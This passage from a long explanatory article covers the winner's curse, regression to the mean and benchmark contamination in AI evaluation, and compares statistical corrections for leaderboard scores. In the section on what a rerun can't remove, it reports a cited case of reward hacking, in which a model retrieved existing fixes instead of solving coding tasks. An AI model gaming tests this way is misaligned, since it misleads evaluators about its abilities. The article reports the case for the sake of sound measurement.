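| The same tasks again | New | Unchanged | Kept | Kept |
| New tasks of the same kind | New | New | Lost | Mostly kept |
| A different benchmark | New | New | Lost, unless it leaked too | Mostly lost |

Evaluators can also check how much the winner's score depended on a lucky set of tasks by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark and scoring it on the other half. This doesn't require writing new tasks.

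### Telling the causes apart

Chance, leaked questions and harder tasks can all lower a leader's score, but they affect the other systems differently.

If the top scores fall because of selection, the systems at the top should drop, those at the bottom should rise, and the average over all the systems should stay about the same. *SOTA or Luck?*, an audit of 14 leaderboards, notes that among systems of equal ability, luck inflates the scores near the top and deflates those near the bottom. If the cause is contamination, the exposed systems should drop wherever they rank, and a system trained before the benchmark existed should score the same as before. If the new tasks are harder, every system should drop, including the weakest and those that never saw the old questions, and people should find the new tasks harder too.

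If 100 equally good systems take a 500-task benchmark, chance should raise the top score by only about 3 percentage points, so a fall of 10 or 15 points on retesting needs another explanation.

Retesting only the top-scoring systems can't show whether their scores fell because of contamination or regression to the mean. A system trained on the test questions is more likely to reach the top, and its later drop can look exactly like regression. Researchers can separate the two causes by also retesting low scorers and systems that weren't exposed to the questions.

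A test's ceiling can hide a decline when a system is tested again. Seeing the answers can add at most 3 points to the score of a system that would have solved 97 percent of a benchmark without them, and the system can lose no more than those 3 points on fresh questions of the same difficulty. Chance also affects scores less near the ceiling. On 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.85 points for a true score of 78 percent but only 0.6 points for 98 percent.

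### The same tasks again

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, retested five AI agents on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by scripts from 0 to 1. Each agent had already done every task once, and the researchers ran it five more times on each task under the same conditions. The benchmark sorts scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the agent, between 18 and 46 percent of the tasks landed in more than one of these bands over the five repeat runs.

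The table shows how each agent did when retested on the tasks it had originally passed or failed. The average changes include only tasks whose results varied.

| Agent's model | Recorded passes that varied | Average change | Recorded failures that varied | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 15 | −0.31 | 9 of 16 | +0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 of 20 | −0.30 | 3 of 13 | +0.67 |
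| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 18 | −0.22 | 2 of 12 | +0.50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3 of 18 | −0.12 | 3 of 11 | +0.27 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 of 13 | −0.24 | 4 of 22 | +0.56 |

The direction of these changes proves little, because a score already at the top or bottom of the scale can only move one way. The totals are more informative. Across its 50 tasks, Sonnet gained the equivalent of about 4.2 tasks on its recorded failures, which nearly cancelled its losses of about 1.6 on recorded passes and 2.3 on partial scores. For every agent, the average score over all the tasks changed by 0.03 or less.

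This is regression to the mean among tasks. Nobody had picked these agents for high scores, so there was no reason to expect their averages to fall. Picking out the tasks an agent passed also selects for luck, so some of those passes will not recur. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

When Sonnet repeated the 87 tasks, 25 percent of them changed band, but in a separate round of runs on 50 of the same tasks, 46 percent did.

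Sediqin and colleagues attribute 78 percent of the variance in Sonnet's results to differences between tasks and 22 percent to differences between runs of the same task. A rerun redraws only the 22 percent, but it would remove more than 22 percent of a leaderboard winner's excess score. In the earlier example of ten equally good systems on 500 tasks, the winner scores 1.8 points too high on average when ρ is 0.6. The 60 percent of the variance that the systems share comes from the tasks, so run luck would make up 22 of the remaining 40 percent, or just over half. Rerunning the winner would therefore remove about 1 point of its excess, and only new tasks would remove the other 0.8. The split will differ between benchmarks, so this is only an illustration.

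In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by chance between runs. They collected 60,000 attempts by three models, each with two kinds of agent software. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer who published the best of ten runs would overstate the system's average by about 2.3 points, and would probably lose most of that on the next run.

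### What a rerun can't remove

Retesting a model on the same benchmark doesn't remove the effect of contamination, because a model that memorized the answers in training can reproduce them each time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark's tasks and their fixes come from public software projects. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

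OpenAI competes with the makers of two of these models, but it found the first signs of contamination in its own. Its evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many they had seen or how many points they gained as a result.

In the same audit, OpenAI's engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and judged 59.4 percent of them flawed. An earlier model had not solved these 138 tasks consistently in 64 runs. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. An able system would fail the flawed tasks, about 82 in all, unless it guessed or remembered the unstated requirement, so a system without such knowledge could hardly score above 84 percent. The best reported score had reached 80.9 percent. Near that level, a system may gain more from having seen the tasks than from being better at programming.

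*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports more recent signs of the same problem on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. The researchers asked two versions of the Chinese model Kimi to list the instructions they had received. By an AI judge's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed at least one rule that existed only in the hidden tests on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 6. In a task about writing four-part harmony, K3.1 Pro gave all four of the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have guessed those, since music textbooks give standard ranges. But guessing doesn't easily explain why K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules on almost six times as many tasks as K3.

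Scores can also fall on a rerun because the test set-up has changed. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same software on the same tasks and varied only the computing resources. Under the strictest limits, 5.8 percent of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, compared with 0.5 percent without limits, and the success rate rose with the resources. Some set-ups let agents look up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that in 63 percent of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. The model's score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access. Chance explains little of that drop, because the weights and tasks were the same and only the set-up had changed.

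### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best-known retest with new tasks comes from image recognition. ImageNet asks a model to say what a photograph shows, and researchers had competed on its test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They then tested old and new models on both sets. These are six of the 65 models in their ranking:

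| Original rank | Model | Original score | New score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 pp |
| 4 | NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 pp |
| 21 | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 pp |
| 43 | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 pp |
| 64 | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 pp |
| 65 | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 pp |

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop. The first was chance in the sample of new images, which with 10,000 images could move a score by only about 1 point. The second was years of tuning on the original images, which would have inflated the old scores. The third was a systematic difference between the two sets of images. If tuning were to blame, the scores of the latest and best models should have dropped most, because developers had had the longest to tune them. But the best models' scores dropped slightly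 less than those of middling models, and the ranking hardly changed.

Selection doesn't explain the drop in scores. The original test has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a score near 80 percent is less than 0.2 points. Choosing the best of 65 models would therefore make its score less than half a point too high. If the drop were regression to the mean, the weakest models should have improved, but they fell by 11 or 12 points.

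The top models' smaller drop in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores have less room to move near 0 or 100 percent. Comparing the odds of a correct answer is fairer. Those odds fell by 40 to 46 percent for all six models in the table, slightly more for the best model than for the worst. A test that was harder for all the models would produce a similar pattern.

### Why the new photographs were harder

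Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the extra difficulty to regression to the mean in the photographs rather than the AI systems.

To build the original ImageNet, people showed each candidate photograph to several workers and asked whether it matched its label. The share who agreed is the photograph's selection frequency, and photographs with a high selection frequency are easy to recognise. Recht and colleagues wanted new photographs with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the originals, so they showed each new candidate to about ten workers and picked a matching set.

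Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a photograph's selection frequency. Most of the photographs on Flickr had lower selection frequencies than the ones already in ImageNet, so a Flickr photograph that eight of ten workers accepted was more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet photograph with the same result. In the same way, a child could be admitted to Terman's study because of a lucky score of 143.

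Engstrom and colleagues use coins as a comparison. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads on the next ten tosses.

To check, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of photographs to 40 new workers each. In the first study, the new photographs had seemed slightly easier, with an average selection frequency of 73 percent against 71 for the old ones. Now the old ones averaged 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7. (Both averages rose partly because the researchers screened their workers more carefully.)

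A simplified version of their model shows how the error grows as n, the number of workers who judge each picture, gets smaller. Two numbers, α and β, describe how selection frequencies vary on Flickr. A set matched on the workers' judgments behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) of the photographs resembles the original ImageNet and the rest resembles unselected Flickr photographs. With α and β both equal to 2, the share is 71 percent for ten workers and 91 percent for 40. This share is also the reliability of the workers' judgments, so it corresponds to r in the retest formula.

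Engstrom and colleagues finally estimated how well the models would have done on new photographs that truly matched the old ones. Reweighting the photographs by the new judgments cut the average fall from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Judgments from 40 workers still contain errors, and two ways of correcting for them reduced the fall to 4.6 or 3.6 points. They prefer 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. The exact figure depends on the curves they fitted, but the direction does not. When they matched photographs using five of the original workers instead of ten, the fall grew from 12 points to 14, as their account predicts.

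The remaining few points could come from tuning or some other difference between the two sets of photographs. So scores can fall sharply on a retest because of regression to the mean, even when none of the models had been lucky. Anyone who builds a new benchmark by choosing tasks for their measured difficulty faces the same problem.

### Fresh mathematics problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care to match the difficulty of the original test, GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and kept them secret.

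The new problems appear to be about as hard as the old GSM8k ones, so difficulty is unlikely to explain any drop in scores. In 15 minutes, people who had not written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 old ones or 4.36 new ones. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Two language models released before GSM8k, which could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

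Some models still fell by up to 8 points. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and of the French company Mistral's, large and small, did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both sets. Selection would have produced falls among the highest scorers and rises among the lowest. The falls instead depended on the developer, which suggests contamination, since models from one developer tend to share training data. Models that gave the text of the old questions a higher probability also tended to fall more, which fits this explanation, though the link was weak.

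The 8-point fall is itself the largest of many noisy results. With tests of this size and scores near 75 percent, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If 50 models had no true fall and their errors were unrelated, the largest apparent fall would average nearly 4 points. The pattern across model families is better evidence than the largest single fall.

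The leading models may also have been exposed to the test problems. The best reported scores on GSM8k were already above 95 percent, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test, and note that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't fall. They also stress that models whose scores fell could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

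School competitions provide new problems every year, so researchers don't have to write their own. *MathArena* (2025) compares models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Many models scored 10 to 20 percent higher on the 2024 problems, which had been online long enough to enter training data, and the researchers attribute this to contamination.

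This is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses that GSM1k avoided. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a model with a true score of 70 percent would typically score about 8 points above or below that, depending on which problems were chosen. All the models took the same two sets, so all their scores would drop if the 2025 problems happened to be harder for AI. The researchers also found similar versions of eight of the new problems online.

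### Fresh and altered coding tasks

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a larger fall. It introduces a benchmark of recent software problems that can be updated with new ones. The best combination tested, the agent software OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, with the same set-up, 19.25 percent of those in the new benchmark.

Selection can't explain this fall of 24 points. The researchers chose the combination because it had done best on the fresh tasks, so any luck in that choice would have raised the lower score and made the fall look smaller.

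The remaining explanations are contamination and harder tasks. The fresh set includes problems from some of the software projects that SWE-bench had used, and the system solved 23.0 percent of those, compared with 18.9 percent of problems from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with the projects may therefore add a few points, but it would have to add far more to explain the whole gap. Engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and removed many unfair ones, which probably made the old benchmark easier. The study doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because it included neither a system that had never seen the old tasks nor programmers who tried both sets.

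In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a retest on much newer tasks. DeepSWE, as Epoch AI (a research institute that tracks AI progress) describes it, has 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. A second benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of them and adjusts the tests to match. The researchers ran two models on both versions:

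| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 pp |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 pp |

The altered tasks were based on the originals, so luck in the choice of tasks should largely cancel out, and these falls are too large to be explained by luck in the runs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that the models may have become too closely fitted to the original tasks. But both models' scores fell by similar amounts, which would also happen if the changes simply made the tasks harder. Testing a model that developers had certainly not tuned on DeepSWE could help show which explanation is right. If its score also fell by 14 points, the altered tasks would just be harder.

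### When a model recites the test

The same researchers found far more direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. They gave four base models questions from 20 benchmarks, each preceded by several solved examples, and let the models keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same benchmark, in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions, and copied a spelling mistake in one of them.

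The researchers then recalculated each model's score, marking as wrong every question the model had recited. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 percent, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two each lost 1.5 points or less.

The corrected scores count every memorised question as wrong, but a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised, so these scores don't estimate what the models would get on new questions. The correction gave ERNIE a score of 3.7 percent on HumanEval. On GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark above, ERNIE recited 80.1 percent of the questions and scored 91.2 percent, or 17.2 percent after the correction. These figures imply that it correctly answered about 86 percent of the questions it had not recited and 92 percent of those it had. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions,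 the corresponding figures are 97 and 99 percent.

The small gaps could mean that ERNIE is good at such questions and gained little from the leak, or that it had memorised many questions it didn't happen to recite. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test it on new questions rather than rerun the old ones.

### A different benchmark

A system's scores on two different benchmarks usually can't be compared directly. A model may score 80 percent on one and 30 percent on the other only because the second has harder questions. The relevant measure is how far the system falls relative to other systems.

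Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put different benchmarks on a common scale. The authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Their formula predicts a model's score from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and with an α of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks shows that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

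They used the scale to ask whether models do better on the benchmarks that developers publicise. Models would do better on these if developers chose versions by their benchmark scores, tuned for the benchmarks, trained on their questions or published only the flattering results. They counted a benchmark as publicised if any of eight leading AI companies had ever reported a score on it. They compared nine publicised benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later.

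Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks than on the others, a gap equal to two to three months of progress at the usual rate. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. Between 10 and 37 percent of the splits gave a gap at least as large, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers gamed benchmarks or reported them selectively.

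The result sets a rough limit on how much the publicised scores could be inflated on average, but it doesn't rule out inflation. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a small effect reliably, and the gap the researchers found is in the expected direction. The test also averages over all the models, while the winner's curse mainly affects the one at the top of each leaderboard. When a model had scores from several set-ups on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest, which could inflate scores in both groups.

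Their data also show that a leading model can do less well on a second benchmark because it rewards different skills, even without luck or leaks. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, where a model has to work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Someone who picks the leader in programming and tests it on geography should therefore expect its lead to shrink. In the retest formula, the difference in skills lowers r, as the switch to a vocabulary test did for Terman's adults.

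### New models on an old test

People sometimes compare an old winner with newer models on the same benchmark and treat the result as a retest. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a benchmark in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model chose the same proposal as experts 60 percent of the time. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models. Two scored near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, and the third scored below that.

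Wang's results can't show whether the August winner's 60 percent was lucky. It could be luck, because with only 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, and the best of ten models that were all guessing would score about 58 percent on average. But the newer models have different weights and different training, so their low scores could reflect a real difference in judgment rather than regression to the mean. Testing for luck would require giving the same model a new set of pairs.

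## Ways to correct the score of a selected system

The surest way to find out how much of a winning system's score was luck is to test it again on new tasks, but someone has to write the tasks and pay for the runs. Without a new test, the only option is to estimate the luck from existing results and subtract it. This correction could be applied, for example, to the 79.2 percent that topped the 500-task benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

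### Shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects an extreme score by moving it toward the mean of a comparison group according to its reliability. The formula is the one that predicted the second scores of Terman's children:

corrected score = M + r × (S − M)

The corrected score is M + r(S − M), where S is the system's score, M is the group's average and r is the reliability. If the group averages 74 and the reliability is 0.8, a leader that scores 79.2 keeps 80 percent of its 5.2-point lead over that average, and its corrected score is about 78.2.

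One round of results is enough to estimate the reliability of a pass-or-fail benchmark, because the scores and the number of tasks determine the standard error. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) do something similar for experiments that compare several treatments, subtracting the error variance from the variance of the observed results to get the variance of the true results. In the example, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the error variance is about 3.3. If the group's scores have a standard deviation of 4.1, their variance is 16.8, and about 80 percent of that reflects true differences.

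The answer depends heavily on the group. These three invented groups all contain the same leader:

| Comparison group | Average | Standard deviation | Reliability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every system on the leaderboard | 50 | 20 | 0.992 | 79.0 |
| Systems of about the same age | 74 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 78.2 |
| The ten highest scorers | 76 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 77.0 |

The average and the reliability have to come from the same group. Combining the leaderboard's average of 50 with a reliability of 0.8 would give 73.4, which is far too low. The ten highest scorers are also a poor group to use, because they were selected for their scores and luck has already raised their average. A better group is one that someone could have named before seeing any results, such as systems of similar age and size.

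The calculation also assumes that the systems' errors are independent, which is reasonable when different people receive each treatment. But systems on a leaderboard take the same tasks, so their errors can be correlated. If the correlation is 0.6, only 40 percent of the error variance contributes to differences between systems. The reliability of the middle group then rises to 0.92, and the corrected score to 78.8.

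Shrinkage can also pull down the score of a system that really is far better than the rest. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated reliability is noisy when the group is small. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, point out that shrinkage removes the winner's curse only on average, and only if the true scores follow the assumed distribution. They tested this with simulations of a programme that picks US neighbourhoods where poor children do well as adults. The ranges shrinkage gave for the chosen neighbourhoods contained the true value from 1 percent to more than 80 percent of the time, depending on the area.

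### Splitting the tasks

A researcher can pick the winner on half of the tasks and report its score on the other half, instead of estimating how much luck raised the winning score. Selection then doesn't inflate the reported score on average, however many systems compete, and the researcher doesn't need to choose a comparison group.

Splitting the tasks makes the score noisier. For a system with a true score of 78 percent, the standard error rises from 1.85 points on 500 tasks to 2.6 on 250. Choosing from less data also leads to worse choices. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on the results of JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. When they picked the best site from half of the data instead of all of it, the chosen site raised earnings by $514 less on average, a loss of more than a quarter.

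Researchers can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, which statisticians call cross-fitting. But different systems may come first in the two halves, and then the average doesn't estimate either system's score. On SWE-bench Verified, where three entries had almost equal chances of coming first, this would probably happen more than half the time.

Xu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the winner from the full benchmark and uses the splits only to measure luck. They ranked the systems on a random half of the tasks, recorded how much higher the top system scored on that half than on the other, and averaged this gap over 200 random splits. The full benchmark has twice as many tasks as a half, so its winner should have about 0.71 (the square root of one half) times as much luck. They multiplied the average gap by this factor and subtracted the result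 from the winner's score on the full benchmark.

Sunaryono's stricter rule for accepting changes to a model also relies on splitting. It cut false improvements to at most 1.7 percent of accepted changes in all five collections of tasks. Because the rule requires a clear gain, it must have rejected some small but real improvements. However, the changes it accepted gained 1.8 to 3.1 times as much on average as those the usual rule accepted.

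### A correction for tuned systems

Zhang and colleagues, who studied automatic searches for better prompts, propose a correction called SIREN. After the search has ended, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of configurations and a set of questions that the search did not use, and randomly splits the questions into two halves. It scores every configuration on one half and gives higher-scoring configurations more weight. It then uses these weights to average the configurations' scores on the other half. The final estimate is the mean over ten such splits.

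SIREN also gives a margin of error. It randomly changes how much each question counts, 2,000 times, and records how much the estimate moves. This reflects that different questions would have led to different weights, and it doesn't require running the search again.

In the tests on mathematics and law questions, SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points, depending on the subject and search method. It correctly judged whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for the highest score on the shortlist. These results are weaker evidence than they look because the reference value came from the same weighting rule and the same answers, with 100,000 splits instead of ten. The close match mostly shows that ten splits are enough.

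The simulations are a better test. SIREN's 95 percent ranges contained the correct value between 93.7 and 96.0 percent of the time. When the configurations were nearly tied, the ranges from a version that gave all the weight to the winner of each split contained it 89.8 percent of the time.

SIREN estimates the average result of picking a configuration at random according to the weights, but most developers deploy the best one. Suppose a shortlist has nine configurations with true scores of 30 percent and one with 40. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, the best one gets only 11 percent of the weight, so the estimate would be about 31 percent. For a developer who deployed the best configuration, that would be nearly 9 points too low. Settings that concentrate the weight on the best scorer would reduce this gap but bring back the problem with near-ties.

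### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

A bootstrap treats the tasks in a benchmark as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have contained, and draws new samples from them. The method that Xu and colleagues used in their audit of 14 leaderboards draws m tasks from a benchmark of N, where m is smaller than N. It needs every system's result on every task. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, it works like this:

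1. Draw 268 tasks at random, returning each one before drawing the next, so that some come up more than once. Keep every system's results on the drawn tasks.
2. Rank the systems again on these tasks alone.
3. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500. The difference estimates how much the luck of the draw helped it.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
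5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), here √(268/500), or 0.73.

The last step, rescaling, is necessary because luck affects scores more on a sample of 268 tasks than on a benchmark of 500. The estimate for first place was 1.12 points, so the average difference before rescaling must have been about 1.5. Each draw keeps all the systems' results on a task together, so the method accounts for shared luck without a guess at how correlated the systems' results are.

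Drawing all 500 tasks each time would underestimate the role of luck. Two systems with the same true score will usually end up a point or two apart by chance. A bootstrap treats that gap as real, so the higher scorer wins too many of the redrawn rankings, and its lead seems to depend less on luck than it did. Smaller samples add noise that hides small gaps like this one but leaves large gaps visible.

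Xu and colleagues checked the method in two ways. First, they split each of the 14 benchmarks in half at random, 200 times. They used one half to pick a winner and correct its score, then compared that score with the winner's score on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points without the correction and 0.73 with it. These errors are larger than on a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks makes the random error about 1.4 times as large.

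The correction did not work equally well on every benchmark. On LiveBench Instruction Following, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high before the correction and still 3.2 too high after it. On Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench scores, the two benchmarks with a clear leader, the correction made the average error larger. Telecom's winner went from 0.2 points too high to 0.4 too low, and pooled LiveBench's from 0.2 too high to 0.6 too low.

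The second check was a simulation with known true scores. Xu and colleagues generated 100 artificial benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified and compared four corrections on the same winners:

| Correction | Average excess left in the winner's score | Typical error of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 pp | 1.97 pp |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 pp | 1.55 pp |
| Ordinary bootstrap, drawing all the tasks | 0.46 pp | 1.62 pp |
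| Shrinkage | 1.10 pp | 1.75 pp |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 pp | 1.64 pp |

Shrinkage did worst, probably because it used all 173 systems as the comparison group. Their scores are so spread out that the reliability is close to 1, and the method lowered the winner's score by only 0.3 points. Splitting removed almost all of the excess, but its corrections varied more across benchmarks, so its typical error was slightly larger than the m-out-of-N bootstrap's.

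Even the best correction is typically off by about 1.5 points, because it removes the average amount of luck in a winning score, and a particular winner may have had more or less than that.

The m-out-of-N bootstrap over-corrects when the winner is well ahead. In Xu and colleagues' example of two systems 10 points apart, the winner's score has almost no excess, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points with larger draws. With draws of only 41 tasks it subtracted 0.82, because noise hid the real gap. For two systems half a point apart, the smaller draws worked better, leaving an excess of 0.05 points, compared with 0.22 for the larger draws.

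So no single value of m is best for every leaderboard. Xu and colleagues set m to N raised to the power 0.9. In further simulations, the typical error with this value was within 8 percent of the error with the best m when systems were closely or widely spaced, but about 50 percent above it when 100 systems were exactly tied.

### Conditioning on having won

Andrews and colleagues correct a winner's score by considering which scores it could have had, given that it won. If the winner scored 79.2 percent and the runner-up 77.2 percent, the winner's possible scores follow a bell curve around its true score, with everything below 77.2 cut off because a lower score would not have won. The corrected score is the true score that would make a result above 79.2 as likely as one between 77.2 and 79.2. This estimate is too high half of the time and too low the other half.

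The table shows the result for three runners-up, assuming a standard error of 1.8 points and unrelated errors:

| Runner-up's score | Winner's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 77.2% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| 78.8% | 79.2% | 73.9% |

The method makes no correction to a winner that is 5 points ahead, so it avoids the bootstrap's problem with clear leaders. But it gives an absurd answer for a near-tie. With a runner-up at 78.8, the winner's corrected score is almost 5 points below the runner-up's raw score, and the 95 percent range runs from about 49 to 82. A much weaker system would also score just above the cut-off in the rare cases when it won, so the calculation can't rule out a very low true score. On a leaderboard such as SWE-bench Verified, where the leaders are two tasks ahead of the third entry, the method is nearly useless by itself.

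Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid for most purposes. It first calculates a range for every system, wide enough that all the ranges together are very likely to contain the true scores. It then does the conditional calculation using only true scores inside the winner's range, which prevents the extreme results. For neighbourhoods in the 50 largest US commuting areas, the uncorrected estimate was that children growing up in the chosen places would rank 12.3 percentile points higher in adult income than those in an average neighbourhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.3 points and the purely conditional estimate was 8.2. The ranges averaged 3.6 points wide for the hybrid and 21.5 for the conditional method.

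*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out two limits of the hybrid. The hybrid needs errors that follow a bell curve and a good estimate of how they are correlated. It also uses up part of its allowed error on the wide ranges, so its range for a clear winner stays slightly wider than necessary. For JOBSTART's best site, which was far ahead, the range was within about 4 percent of the uncorrected one.

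### Which correction to use

Berman and colleagues distinguish between the true score of the chosen system and the true score of the best one. Suppose these are 78.0 and 78.5, and the chosen system's reported score is 79.2. The reported score is then 1.2 points too high for the chosen system, but only 0.7 too high as an estimate of the best true score on the list. A firm about to install the chosen system needs that system's true score, while someone following progress across the field may want the best system's.

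A simulation study of experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants found that no method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were about equally good, and the uncorrected result was best when one was far ahead. For deciding which treatment to use, the study recommends taking the higher result, since splitting the data wastes information. It also warns that corrections usually add noise. A firm comparing a new system with its present one could miss a real gain because the corrected estimate is too uncertain.

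These were small experiments on people, so the recommendations may not carry over exactly to benchmarks with hundreds of shared tasks. But the broad pattern, that a correction helps more the closer the leaders are, agrees with Xu and colleagues' results.

### Confirming tests

A confirming test is a second test, on fresh tasks, of a system the evaluator has already chosen. Its score needs no correction because the new tasks played no part in the choice. The evaluator has to report the new score by itself, because averaging it with the old one would bring back part of the luck in the old score.

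The corrections are still useful here because they predict how far a score should fall. The corrected score for SWE-bench Verified's leaders is 78.3 percent, with a typical error of about 1.6 points. A new 500-task test adds a standard error of 1.85 points, for a combined standard error of about 2.4. A fresh test of equal difficulty should therefore give a result between roughly 74 and 83 percent about 95 percent of the time. A score of 70 percent would need an explanation other than regression to the mean, such as contamination.

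Andrews and colleagues made a prediction of this kind for JOBSTART. At the best site, in San Jose, the training had raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The US Department of Labor then had 12 other sites copy the programme, and their trainees earned $1,135 less than people who did not get the training. Regression to the mean could not explain this failure. San Jose had been so far ahead of the other sites that the corrections changed its estimate by $3 at most, and the predicted range for the new sites contained only gains. Something about the programme or its surroundings must therefore have been different. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the trial's standard errors, but the true ones would have to be at least 1.7 times larger to change this conclusion.

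Evaluators should retest the near-misses as well as the winner. Terman retested only children he had chosen, and without a control group he couldn't separate chance from other causes of any change in their scores. Near-misses are also worth retesting because any of them may be the best system. On SWE-bench Verified, evaluators would retest the 13 entries in the leading tier. Testing each on 500 new tasks would take 6,500 attempts, compared with 86,500 to double the benchmark for all 173 entries.

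But if the evaluator then picks the highest of the 13 new scores, the winner's curse applies again. With 13 equally good systems and a ρ of 0.6, that score would be about 2 points too high on average. Naming one system before the retest and reporting its new score avoids this. An evaluator who wants to choose again can correct the new top score with the bootstrap or test the new winner on a third set of tasks.

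### How many tasks are enough

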